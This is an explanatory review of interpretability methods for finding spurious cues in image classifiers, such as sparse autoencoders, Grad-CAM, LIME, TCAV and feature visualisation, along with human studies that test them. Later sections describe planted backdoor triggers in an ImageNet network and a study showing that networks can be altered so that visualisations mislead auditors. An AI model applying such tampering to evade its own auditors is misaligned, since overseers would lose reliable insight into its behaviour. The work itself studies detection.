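$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $z$ lists how active each dictionary feature is, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ to minimise

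$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so most entries of $z$ end up at zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Another common version, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Stevens and colleagues used a dictionary of 24,576 features for layers with 768 neurons and trained it on 100 million lists of values, each from one image patch.

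An engineer could use such a dictionary to test the berry cue as follows.

1. Run the classifier on a large collection of food photographs, record one layer's values for every patch, and train a sparse autoencoder on them.
2. Select patches that show berries and list the most active features. For each feature, look at the patches in the whole collection that activate it most, and keep one that responds to berries on waffles, on pancakes and in bowls.
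3. Encode a photograph of a berry pancake and record the reconstruction error $x - \hat x$.
4. Set the berry feature to zero in every patch, decode the result and add the recorded error back.
5. Pass the modified values through the rest of the classifier and measure how far the waffle logit falls.
6. Repeat the test with other features that are about equally active in the same photograph.

Adding the error back matters because the reconstruction is imperfect and could change the logit by itself. Steps 3 and 4 together amount to subtracting the berry direction $d$ in proportion to the berry feature's activity:

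$$x' = x - z_{\text{berry}}\,d, \qquad \Delta = f_{\text{waffle}}(x) - f_{\text{waffle}}(x')$$

In the toy classifier, the berry pancake has a berry value of 4. Suppressing the berry feature lowers the waffle logit from 5 to 1 and the pancake logit from 4 to 3, so the label changes to "pancake". This test doesn't change the pixels, so unlike editing photographs with a generative model, it cannot accidentally add a faint grid. But if several features carry evidence about berries, suppressing one may have little effect even though the classifier relies on berries.

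Stevens and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on a CLIP-based classifier of 200 bird species. Suppressing a feature for blue feathers changed the prediction for a blue jay to "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a feature for yellow feathers changed the prediction for a tropical kingbird to "gray kingbird". In a second network, which labels every part of a scene, suppressing a sand feature changed the labels of sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels almost unchanged.

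These are selected examples, with no count of how often the procedure works, and the feathers are core features. Still, the examples show that suppressing a feature can have a specific and sensible effect, as a test of the berry cue requires.

### Mixed features and distributed evidence

In step 2 of the procedure, a few pictures can suggest the wrong name for a feature. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in the network DINOv2 that responded to images of Brazil, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps.

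Sharma trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on a classifier that identified 70 aircraft families with 92% accuracy. The dictionary reproduced 99.8% of the variance in the layer's values, but many of its features had no single meaning. One responded mainly to the fairings under the wings but also to parts of the fuselage. Another responded to rear landing gear and sometimes to engines, and its 50 strongest patches all came from Boeing 737s.

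The difficulty with the landing-gear feature also applies to waffles. A feature whose strongest patches all show berries on waffles could represent berries, berries on waffles, or a typical waffle photograph. Suppressing it would lower the waffle logit in all three cases, so the engineer also needs to check whether it is active on a bowl of berries. Sharma also concludes that the evidence for a prediction is often spread over several features and several parts of the image. Blurring patches and suppressing features, with random patches and features as controls, can help measure how much each contributes.

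Single neurons are usually harder to interpret than sparse autoencoder features. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated neurons and features without knowing which were which. Both groups found the features easier to interpret in every layer. The researchers then described 6,600 features by hand. Early layers mostly had features for colours and lines, and later layers had more for objects and their parts.

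The replacement model itself links these features across layers. It starts with the features in the last layer that matter most for a class, then works backwards, keeping the features in each earlier layer that most affect those already selected. To estimate the effect of feature $u$ on the logit through a later feature $d$, it uses

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u_0)$$

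where $u_0$ is the median value of $u$ over the dataset. For waffles, such a chain might lead from red blobs through berries to the waffle logit. The researchers checked how much of the original logit survived when they kept only the selected features. Averaged over different numbers of features, the figure was 94% for an ordinary vision transformer, compared with 61% for the best selection of neurons and 30% for random features.

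This supports using the chains to look for cues. The repair described earlier is more direct evidence. Removing one autoencoder feature per class improved the AUC on Spurious ImageNet, so those features must have contributed to the false scores.

### Components of CLIP

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, used sparse autoencoders to find out what CLIP relies on when it compares an image with the text of a class name. They estimate the contribution of feature $j$ to the similarity $y$ between an image and a text as

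$$R_j = z_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j} \approx y - y\big|_{z_j = 0}$$

This approximates the effect of suppressing a feature without rerunning the network for each feature. In tests on ImageNet photographs, suppressing features in order of $R_j$ lowered the similarity much faster than suppressing them in random order.

To find mistakes, the researchers calculated how much each feature normally contributes for images of a class. They then looked at images that CLIP confidently but wrongly matched to that class. If a feature contributed more than three standard deviations above its normal level, they inspected it by hand. They found over 220 failure cases of four kinds: words with several meanings (such as "crane"), compound nouns (such as "Egyptian cat"), writing in the image, and spurious correlations. The photographs of waffles that CLIP labelled "waffle iron" look like a compound-noun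 failure.

Dreyer and colleagues also compared text prompts with linear classifiers trained on CLIP's internal features for ImageNet images. The prompts were less vulnerable to spurious correlations but did much worse with ambiguous words and with writing in the image. This is probably because a classifier trained on labelled photographs learns whatever accompanies the object in those photographs, whereas a prompt brings in the other meanings of its words. A linear classifier trained on waffle photographs might therefore avoid the waffle-iron mistake but rely on the berries.

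The researchers found a cue of this type in a linear classifier for melanoma, built on a medical version of CLIP. Two of its most influential features responded to a red or pink tint. When they added red to the test images, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other lesions. General damage to the images would probably have lowered both figures, which suggests that the classifier used red as evidence against melanoma. They then trained a new classifier with random changes along the red direction, which made redness a less reliable guide to the label. Adding red to the images lowered this classifier's accuracy on melanomas by only 5 points.

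### Class weights that drift towards a cue

CLIP represents images and words as lists of numbers in the same space, so researchers can compare a classifier's weights with words. Păduraru and colleagues use this in a method called BEE. They set a linear classifier's initial weights for each class to CLIP's representation of the class name, such as "waffle", and then train the classifier on labelled photographs. If berries help to separate the training waffles from other foods, training should move the waffle weights towards CLIP's representation of "berries".

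To find candidates, BEE generates captions for the training photographs, extracts phrases from them and discards those related to any class. It then scores each remaining phrase $c$ for class $k$:

$$s_k(c) = w_k \cdot m(c) - \min_{k'} w_{k'} \cdot m(c)$$

where $w_k$ is the trained weight vector and $m(c)$ is CLIP's representation of the phrase. Subtracting the lowest similarity found for any class lowers the score of phrases that resemble all classes equally. BEE sorts the phrases by score and makes the cut where the curve bends most sharply.

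The formula uses only the weights after training. If "berries" has a similarity of 0.20 to the waffle weights before training and 0.35 afterwards, and its lowest similarity to any class after training is 0.05, its score is 0.30, but only 0.15 of the similarity came from training. An engineer who wants to know what the classifier learned from the new photographs can also compute the change in similarity, $(w_k - w_k^0)\cdot m(c)$, where $w_k^0$ is the initial weight vector. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that BEE does not separate cues in the new dataset from associations that CLIP already had.

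They tested three of the cues it found on ImageNet by generating 1,000 pictures of each of the following scenes, with and without the cue.

| Animal and added cue | Correct without cue | Correct with cue | Label that the cue suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl, firemen | 100% | 5.3% | "fire truck", 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog, man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | "crossword", 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog, shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | "American lobster", 37.2% |

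The paper's headline figure, a drop in ImageNet accuracy of up to 95%, is for the peafowl in these generated pictures, not for the effect of firemen on accuracy across ImageNet as a whole.

The last column is better evidence of a cue than the fall in accuracy, because adding people and food also makes the scene more crowded, which could itself cause errors. Almost all the errors on peafowl were "fire truck", though there was no fire truck in the picture. For the Bernese mountain dog, more than half of the errors were labels other than lobster, so much of the fall in accuracy may be unrelated to the supposed lobster cue. Păduraru and colleagues repeated the peafowl test with a second image generator. The classifier correctly labelled all 20 pictures without a firefighter and 10 of the 20 with one, and it labelled the other 10 "fire truck".

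BEE needs no misclassified photographs, so it could find the berry cue even if every waffle in the collection had berries. In a related test, the researchers removed all the exceptions from the Waterbirds training set, then penalised differences in how similar the two classes were to the phrases BEE had found. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43% to 58%, compared with 47% when they used random phrases. On portraits, the same penalty raised worst-group accuracy only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

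BEE can only find cues that appear in the captions and pass its filter. An automatic caption would probably not mention a carton factory's watermark. BEE might also discard strawberries as a possible cue for another food, because "strawberry" is itself an ImageNet class.

### Gradients on misclassified images

If an engineer does have misclassified photographs, the classifier's gradients can suggest what would correct them. A 2026 method by Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, first splits a layer's values into a small number of concepts that can only add to one another, never cancel. For each mistake, it then changes these values, not the network's weights, in the direction that makes the correct label more likely. A berry concept should disappear from a pancake labelled "waffle" and appear in a waffle that the classifier missed. The score of a concept is

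$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E_{\text{missed}} + E_{\text{false}}\big)$$

where $E_{\text{missed}}$ is the share of missed waffles in which the step switches the concept on, minus the share in which it switches it off. $E_{\text{false}}$ is the share of false waffles in which the step switches it off, minus the share in which it switches it on.

Vitry and colleagues expect core features to score lower, since a missed waffle should still have its grid. This may not hold when something hides the grid. In the worked calculation, the classifier misses only waffles with neither berries nor a visible grid. If the step is large enough to switch either concept fully on or off, it adds both to every missed waffle. Among the false waffles, it removes berries from 85% and a grid from 17%. Berries score 0.92 and the grid 0.58, so the ranking is right. But Vitry and colleagues suppress every concept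 that scores above 0.55, which here would include the grid.

On Waterbirds, suppressing the selected concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 46% to 64%, while suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 44%. On portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the known cue was gender, suppressing the selected concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 43% to 54%. Random suppression gave 45%, but with a standard error of 18 points, so that comparison is weak. The selected concepts correlated only slightly with gender, and some seemed to respond to the length and shape of the hair.

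### Are sparse autoencoders better than simpler methods?

A sparse autoencoder that finds a real cue is unnecessary if a simpler method finds it too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks, using either a language model's internal values or features from a sparse autoencoder. When they chose the best method for each task on validation data, including the autoencoder among the options slightly lowered average performance. It also brought no consistent benefit when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

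One task was to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's. A single autoencoder feature did this fairly well, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers checked the dataset and found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, while the human texts more often ended with a space. Although people recommend sparse autoencoders for this kind of discovery, the researchers could have found the cue without one. When they ran an ordinary linear classifier over 2.8 million words and word fragments from other texts, it also responded most to punctuation.

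The features can also be narrower than their names suggest. One that seemed to detect the phrase "living room" did so almost perfectly in English text but did not respond to the French translation. A "berry" feature might respond to strawberries but not blueberries, and an engineer who suppressed it would underestimate how much the classifier relies on berries.

Two other studies were more favourable to autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues (2024) reported a slight advantage for autoencoder features combined over a whole text, and Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported one on safety-related tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues reply that both studies used weak comparisons. In their tests, autoencoder features combined over the whole text beat a simpler classifier on 19.6% of the datasets when that classifier saw only the end of the text, but on only 8.7% when it too could use the whole text.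 Kantamneni and colleagues nevertheless accept that an autoencoder can separate several independent features, whereas a single linear classifier gives only one direction.

These results may not carry over to images, but the closest comparison on images gave a similar result. In the repair test on Spurious ImageNet, SpuFix, which relies on neural PCA, did slightly better than removing autoencoder features. SpuFix requires people to have already labelled the spurious components, while finding each autoencoder feature took only one image.

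A simple alternative to using a sparse autoencoder is to run the waffle classifier on many photographs without waffles and look at those with the highest waffle logits. If most of them show bowls of berries, an engineer has found the cue. If they show berries, cream and white plates together, separate autoencoder features for each would help show which of them raises the logit.

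## Tests of whether explanation tools reveal an unknown cue

Many of the methods described so far end with a person looking at pictures and naming what they have in common. To test how well people do this, experimenters have planted cues in classifiers and given people an explanation tool.

An explanation tool can be good for confirming a suspected cue but of little use for discovering an unknown one. An engineer who suspects berries can run the tool on photographs with berries and check whether it marks them. If the engineer has no cue in mind, they have to choose photographs without knowing what to look for, notice something odd in the output and work out what it is.

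### What a heatmap leaves out

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a widely used method for making heatmaps. It works on convolutional networks, in which each feature of the later layers is a small map of values, one for each part of the photograph. Grad-CAM first calculates how much the logit $y$ of a class would change with each value in feature map $A^k$, and averages the results into one weight per feature. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

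$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give the position in the map, and $Z$ is the number of positions. Selvaraju and colleagues used networks with maps of 14 × 14 cells, so each cell of the heatmap covers 16 × 16 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide.

A highlighted waffle doesn't reveal whether the berries or the grid contributed to the score, because the heatmap sums over features. Suppose the toy waffle classifier had feature maps with weights of 2 for grid, 1 for berries and 0.5 for browned surface. A cell with a clear grid (3), no berries and a browned surface (2) gets 6 + 0 + 1 = 7. A cell with the same browning, where berries (4) hide most of the grid (1), gets 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, so both cells are equally bright. The heatmap could separate the berries from the grid only if the berries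 lay beside the waffle.

Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. Their heatmap for "tiger cat" covers the cat but is too coarse to show why the network chose that kind of cat, so they multiply it by a finer map to bring out the stripes and eyes.

Grad-CAM has nevertheless helped people find a cue that nobody planted. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on other images from the search engine but was only 82% accurate on a separate test set. The heatmaps marked faces and hairstyles, and the network had mislabelled several female doctors and male nurses. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of images the same, and a retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced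 test set. The heatmaps showed where to look, but the researchers also needed the mistakes and the skewed training set to identify the cue as gender.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran the best-known test of this kind with human subjects, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. It was a simple classifier for telling huskies from wolves, trained on 20 photographs hand-picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

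Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were correct. The two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, a method that hides different segments of a photograph and estimates how much each segment contributes to the answer.

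| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nobody had told the students about the snow, so this counts as discovery, but the conditions were very favourable. Snow is easy to see and name, and both mistakes were clues to it. Almost half of the students thought of it without any explanation. The students also answered twice, so some of the improvement may come from the second look.

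*LIMEtree* (2020) also argues that replacing a patch of snow with its average colour may hardly affect the classifier, because the resulting off-white patch still looks like snow. That study used a different classifier from the one the students saw, and it chose among many classes. The 60 test photographs made clear that the students' classifier relied on light backgrounds, so the criticism concerns LIME's measurements more than the existence of the cue. Replacing berries with their average colour could fail in the same way, because it would leave red blobs.

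Ribeiro and colleagues also tested text, where an unknown cue seems easier to discover because a highlighted word already has a name. A classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism was 94% accurate on posts from its own source but only 57% accurate on other web pages about religion. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning improved it by deleting words that looked irrelevant, in three rounds totaling about 11 minutes of work.

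### Signals in X-rays

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, separated the two tasks. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three signals in one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network had learned the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They classed the network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of its answers changed to the class with the planted signal. They classed a network as normal if the figure was below 10% for every signal and class.

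The researchers tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, concept activation vectors (TCAV) and a ranking of the training images that most influenced an answer. For the heatmaps, they measured visual similarity on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays, where the ideal heatmap marks only the tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
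|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag visible: relying network and ideal heatmap | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag visible: normal network and ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| No tag: relying network and normal network | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that heatmaps can highlight a visible tag that the network uses. But the values in the second row are not much lower, so heatmaps also tend to highlight the tag when the network does not use it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it.

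The third row represents an engineer who does not know about the tag and looks only at X-rays without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert this engineer. The two networks' heatmaps did differ for three of the methods, as the low similarities show, but an engineer normally has only one network and could not see the difference. The heatmaps also could not mark the tag, because it was not in the pictures.

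When the researchers tested for each cue by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with few false alarms but missed the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the results for networks that relied on a cue were too similar to those for normal networks to reveal the problem. The ranking of training images also worked only if the user already knew which test images to inspect.

In a separate study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model. Only some participants knew about the possible signals. The table shows the median ratings.

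| Explanation | Normal classifier, not told | Normal classifier, told | Relying classifier, not told | Relying classifier, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the signals and used TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the tools was effective for people who did not know about the signals, which is fair if effective means leading people to reject the classifier. But heatmaps and TCAV lowered these people's median rating of the faulty classifier from 4 to 3 while leaving the normal one at 4, so the explanations seem to have made them more cautious.

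Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often contain information about a cue that people fail to see. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, using pictures of simple shapes. They then trained another classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps, 80% to 89% with influential training images and 71% to 74% with concepts.

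With heatmaps, the second classifier reached 84% to 90% even on images of the marked class that did not contain the signal. The heatmaps evidently carry information about the fault, but the experiment does not show that they can reveal an unknown cue, because the second classifier learned from 140 networks whose faults the researchers already knew. An engineer whose classifier relies on an unknown berry cue has no such collection.

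### Twelve planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark by training one ImageNet network to associate 12 triggers with unrelated labels. Four triggers are small pasted pictures, such as a smiley face that produces "bullfrog". Four are visual styles, such as wood grain applied to the whole image. The other four are everyday objects that occur naturally in photographs, namely a fork (labelled "cicada"), an apple ("bucket"), a sandwich ("cellphone") and a donut ("spoonbill"). The researchers altered about one training image in 3,000 for each pasted picture or style, and relabelled about one in 1,500 for each everyday object. Overall accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points.

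Researchers first tested 16 attribution tools on 100 images that contained a pasted trigger, and measured how well each heatmap matched the trigger's location. They compared the tools with an edge detector, which marks outlines in the image without using the network. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other tools, including LIME, did modestly better than the edge detector on average, but the rest, including a version of Grad-CAM, did not.

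This result is poor even though every image contained the trigger, which made the task easier. However, the measure is strict enough that a heatmap marking only the smile on the smiley face would score badly for missing the rest of the trigger, even though a person might recognise the face at once.

Casper and colleagues then tested nine tools that generate or select pictures to show what produces a given label. These tools don't need photographs that contain the trigger. Of 1,000 people, 100 saw each tool's pictures and the other 100 saw pictures from all nine tools. They tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table shows the four best tools, with averages calculated from the published results for each trigger.

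| Tool | Pasted pictures | Styles | Everyday objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches made by adjusting an image generator's internal values | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Patches made by retraining the generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| Natural pictures chosen to resemble such patches | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Feature visualisation of the class score | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| All nine tools combined | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

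Success rates varied widely between triggers, which the overall figures don't show. With the best single tool, 98% of people identified the fork and 99% the sandwich, but only 1% identified the jaguar-fur style. With the retrained generator, 100% identified the sandwich but only 1% the fork. Because success with one trigger is a poor predictor of success with another, Casper and colleagues recommend using several tools together.

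Choosing from eight options is easier than discovering an unknown cue. Someone who sees a vague object with prongs can pick "fork" from a list, but might not think of a fork without the list.

### Naming secret triggers

In a later competition, entrants did not have this help and had to name the triggers themselves. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four more everyday objects that acted as triggers in the same network. A spoon made the network output "lawn mower", a carrot "drum", a chair "coho salmon" and a potted plant "punching bag".

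| Entry | Triggers named |
|---|---|
| TextCAVs | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | 1 of 4 |

TextCAVs uses CLIP to turn a word into a direction in the network's internal features, then measures how sensitive a label is to that direction, so it needs no example photographs of the concept. A language model suggested the words. RFLA-Gen2, an improved version of the retrained image generator, also beat the earlier record on the original 12 triggers. Styles remained hard for people to recognise with any tool.

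These results show that people can discover an unknown object without a photograph in which it causes a mistake. But both entries that found all four triggers compared the altered network with a clean one. This comparison removes the normal associations of each class and leaves the planted ones. An engineer with a waffle classifier would not have a matching network trained without the berry cue. A public classifier trained on other photographs might serve as a substitute, unless berries are also common in its waffle photographs.

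### How closely a planted trigger resembles berries

Casper and colleagues consider the everyday objects the most realistic triggers, and compare the link they planted between forks and cicadas to the link that ImageNet networks naturally learn between forks and food. However, they planted their link by relabelling photographs of forks as "cicada" whether or not they showed a cicada, so the fork was often the only evidence for the label. A photograph of a waffle with berries still shows a waffle, so the network can learn to use both the waffle and the berries.

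Casper and colleagues note that planted triggers tend to create strong associations, which may make them easier to find than real faults. However, the everyday triggers produced the planted label in only 18% to 43% of test images.

A planted trigger is also easy to notice because it is unrelated to the label. A fork in a picture generated for "cicada" looks suspicious, but berries in a picture generated for "waffle" look like a normal breakfast. In the competition, the SNAFUE entry wrongly named boxing gloves as the planted trigger for "punching bag", but they could well be a natural cue that the network learned from ordinary photographs. The entrants who used Prototype Generation reported that strong natural features tended to obscure the planted ones. A benchmark with one correct answer per label counts natural cues as errors, although they are what an engineer would most want to find.

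### Can visualisations be trusted?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations show arbitrary pictures while its classifications of photographs barely change. An outside auditor therefore cannot rely on visualisations alone.

They also found a problem in an unaltered network, Inception-V1. If a visualisation for "cat" shows which features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same internal features as photographs of cats. Through the first two thirds of the layers, activations from a visualisation matched those from photographs of the same class only about as well as activations from photographs of unrelated classes did. The match improved only in the last third.

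Their third argument is mathematical. Suppose someone knows the images that give a function $f$ its highest and lowest values, and uses them to predict its value on other images with some rule $D$. For any such rule, there is a network with the same two images for which the prediction is wrong on some image $x$ by at least half the range:

$$|f(x) - D(x)| \ge \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

If nothing else is known about a classifier, using its highest-scoring picture to predict how it scores other pictures is no better than always guessing the midpoint of the score range. For example, one waffle classifier might give a high score only to pictures with both berries and a grid, and another to pictures with either. Both could give their highest score to the same picture of a berry waffle, but only the second would label a bowl of berries "waffle". Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations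 to explore a network but not to confirm what it does. Neuhaus and colleagues did this when they checked their visualised cues on real photographs. They also used adversarially robust networks, which the Inception-V1 result does not cover.

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, replied with a method that produces more natural activations. It adjusts the pixels directly, penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels, and randomly rotates, shifts and rescales the image during the process. They compared each generated image's activations with the average activations of 100 photographs of its class. In a ResNet-18, the mean rank correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.50 for individual photographs of the class and 0.41 for photographs of other classes. In Inception-V1, the figures were 0.56, 0.50 and 0.40. The method does well on the activation test, although they chose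 their settings partly to maximise the same measure and tested only 11 classes.

Tagade and Rumbelow also used the method to predict mistakes. The image generated for "academic gown" showed a prominent face, while the one for "mortarboard", a graduation cap, had only a faint one. They predicted that the network would mistake mortarboards for academic gowns when a face was visible. Photographs without gowns provided an independent check. Accuracy on mortarboards was 92% without a face and 71% with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 5% to 25%. An engineer would need to make this kind of discovery about the berry cue.

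The face in the gown picture was also light-skinned, and accuracy on gowns was 73% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people. Each group had about 50 photographs, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Tagade and Rumbelow respond to the mathematical argument by arguing that ordinary test sets have the same weakness, because two networks can agree on every test image and still differ on others. They recommend using visualisations alongside such tests. They concede that their method does not solve the problem of deliberately altered networks.

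### Whether concept explanations match the classifier

Concept-based explanations can also be unreliable, because their results can change with the photographs used to compute them. Rane and colleagues raised a probe's score for a microscope lens just by choosing different test images for the same network.

Even with suitable photographs, the concepts may not account for the classifier's output. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested seven methods that find concepts without human labels. Each method gives every class a few concepts and an importance for each. If these explain the logit, a simple weighted sum should reproduce it:

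$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, c_{ik}(x)$$

Here $c_{ik}(x)$ is the strength of concept $k$ for class $i$ in image $x$, and $\alpha_{ik}$ is the concept's importance for that class. Kumar and Ahuja convert the estimated logits into probabilities and measure how much probability is assigned to the wrong classes.

They first checked their measure by replacing the importances with random numbers. Their measure correctly showed a large error, while an earlier one still gave a perfect score because it did not depend on the importances.

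All seven methods did poorly when they used five concepts per class to explain a ResNet-50 that classified 101 kinds of object. The best, a sparse autoencoder, put an average of 20% of the probability on the wrong classes, and the worst put 93% there. One method reproduced the network's top label for 99% of images but still misplaced 63% of the probability. This is probably because most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class. Concepts found in waffle photographs may therefore work badly on photographs of pancakes, where an engineer most needs to know how berries affect the network's prediction.

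Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the network. They use a demanding standard, in which a few concepts must reproduce the scores of every class. An explanation that included berries but omitted the browned surface would get the toy classifier's pancake logit wrong, but the engineer could still use it to decide which cue to test. Their measure also applies only to the last layer.

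They also object to the common practice of testing a concept by deleting it. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, may affect other concepts, and can produce internal values that no real photograph would. The same objection applies to suppressing a berry feature in a sparse autoencoder, so an engineer who finds a cue that way should also test it on edited or newly collected photographs.
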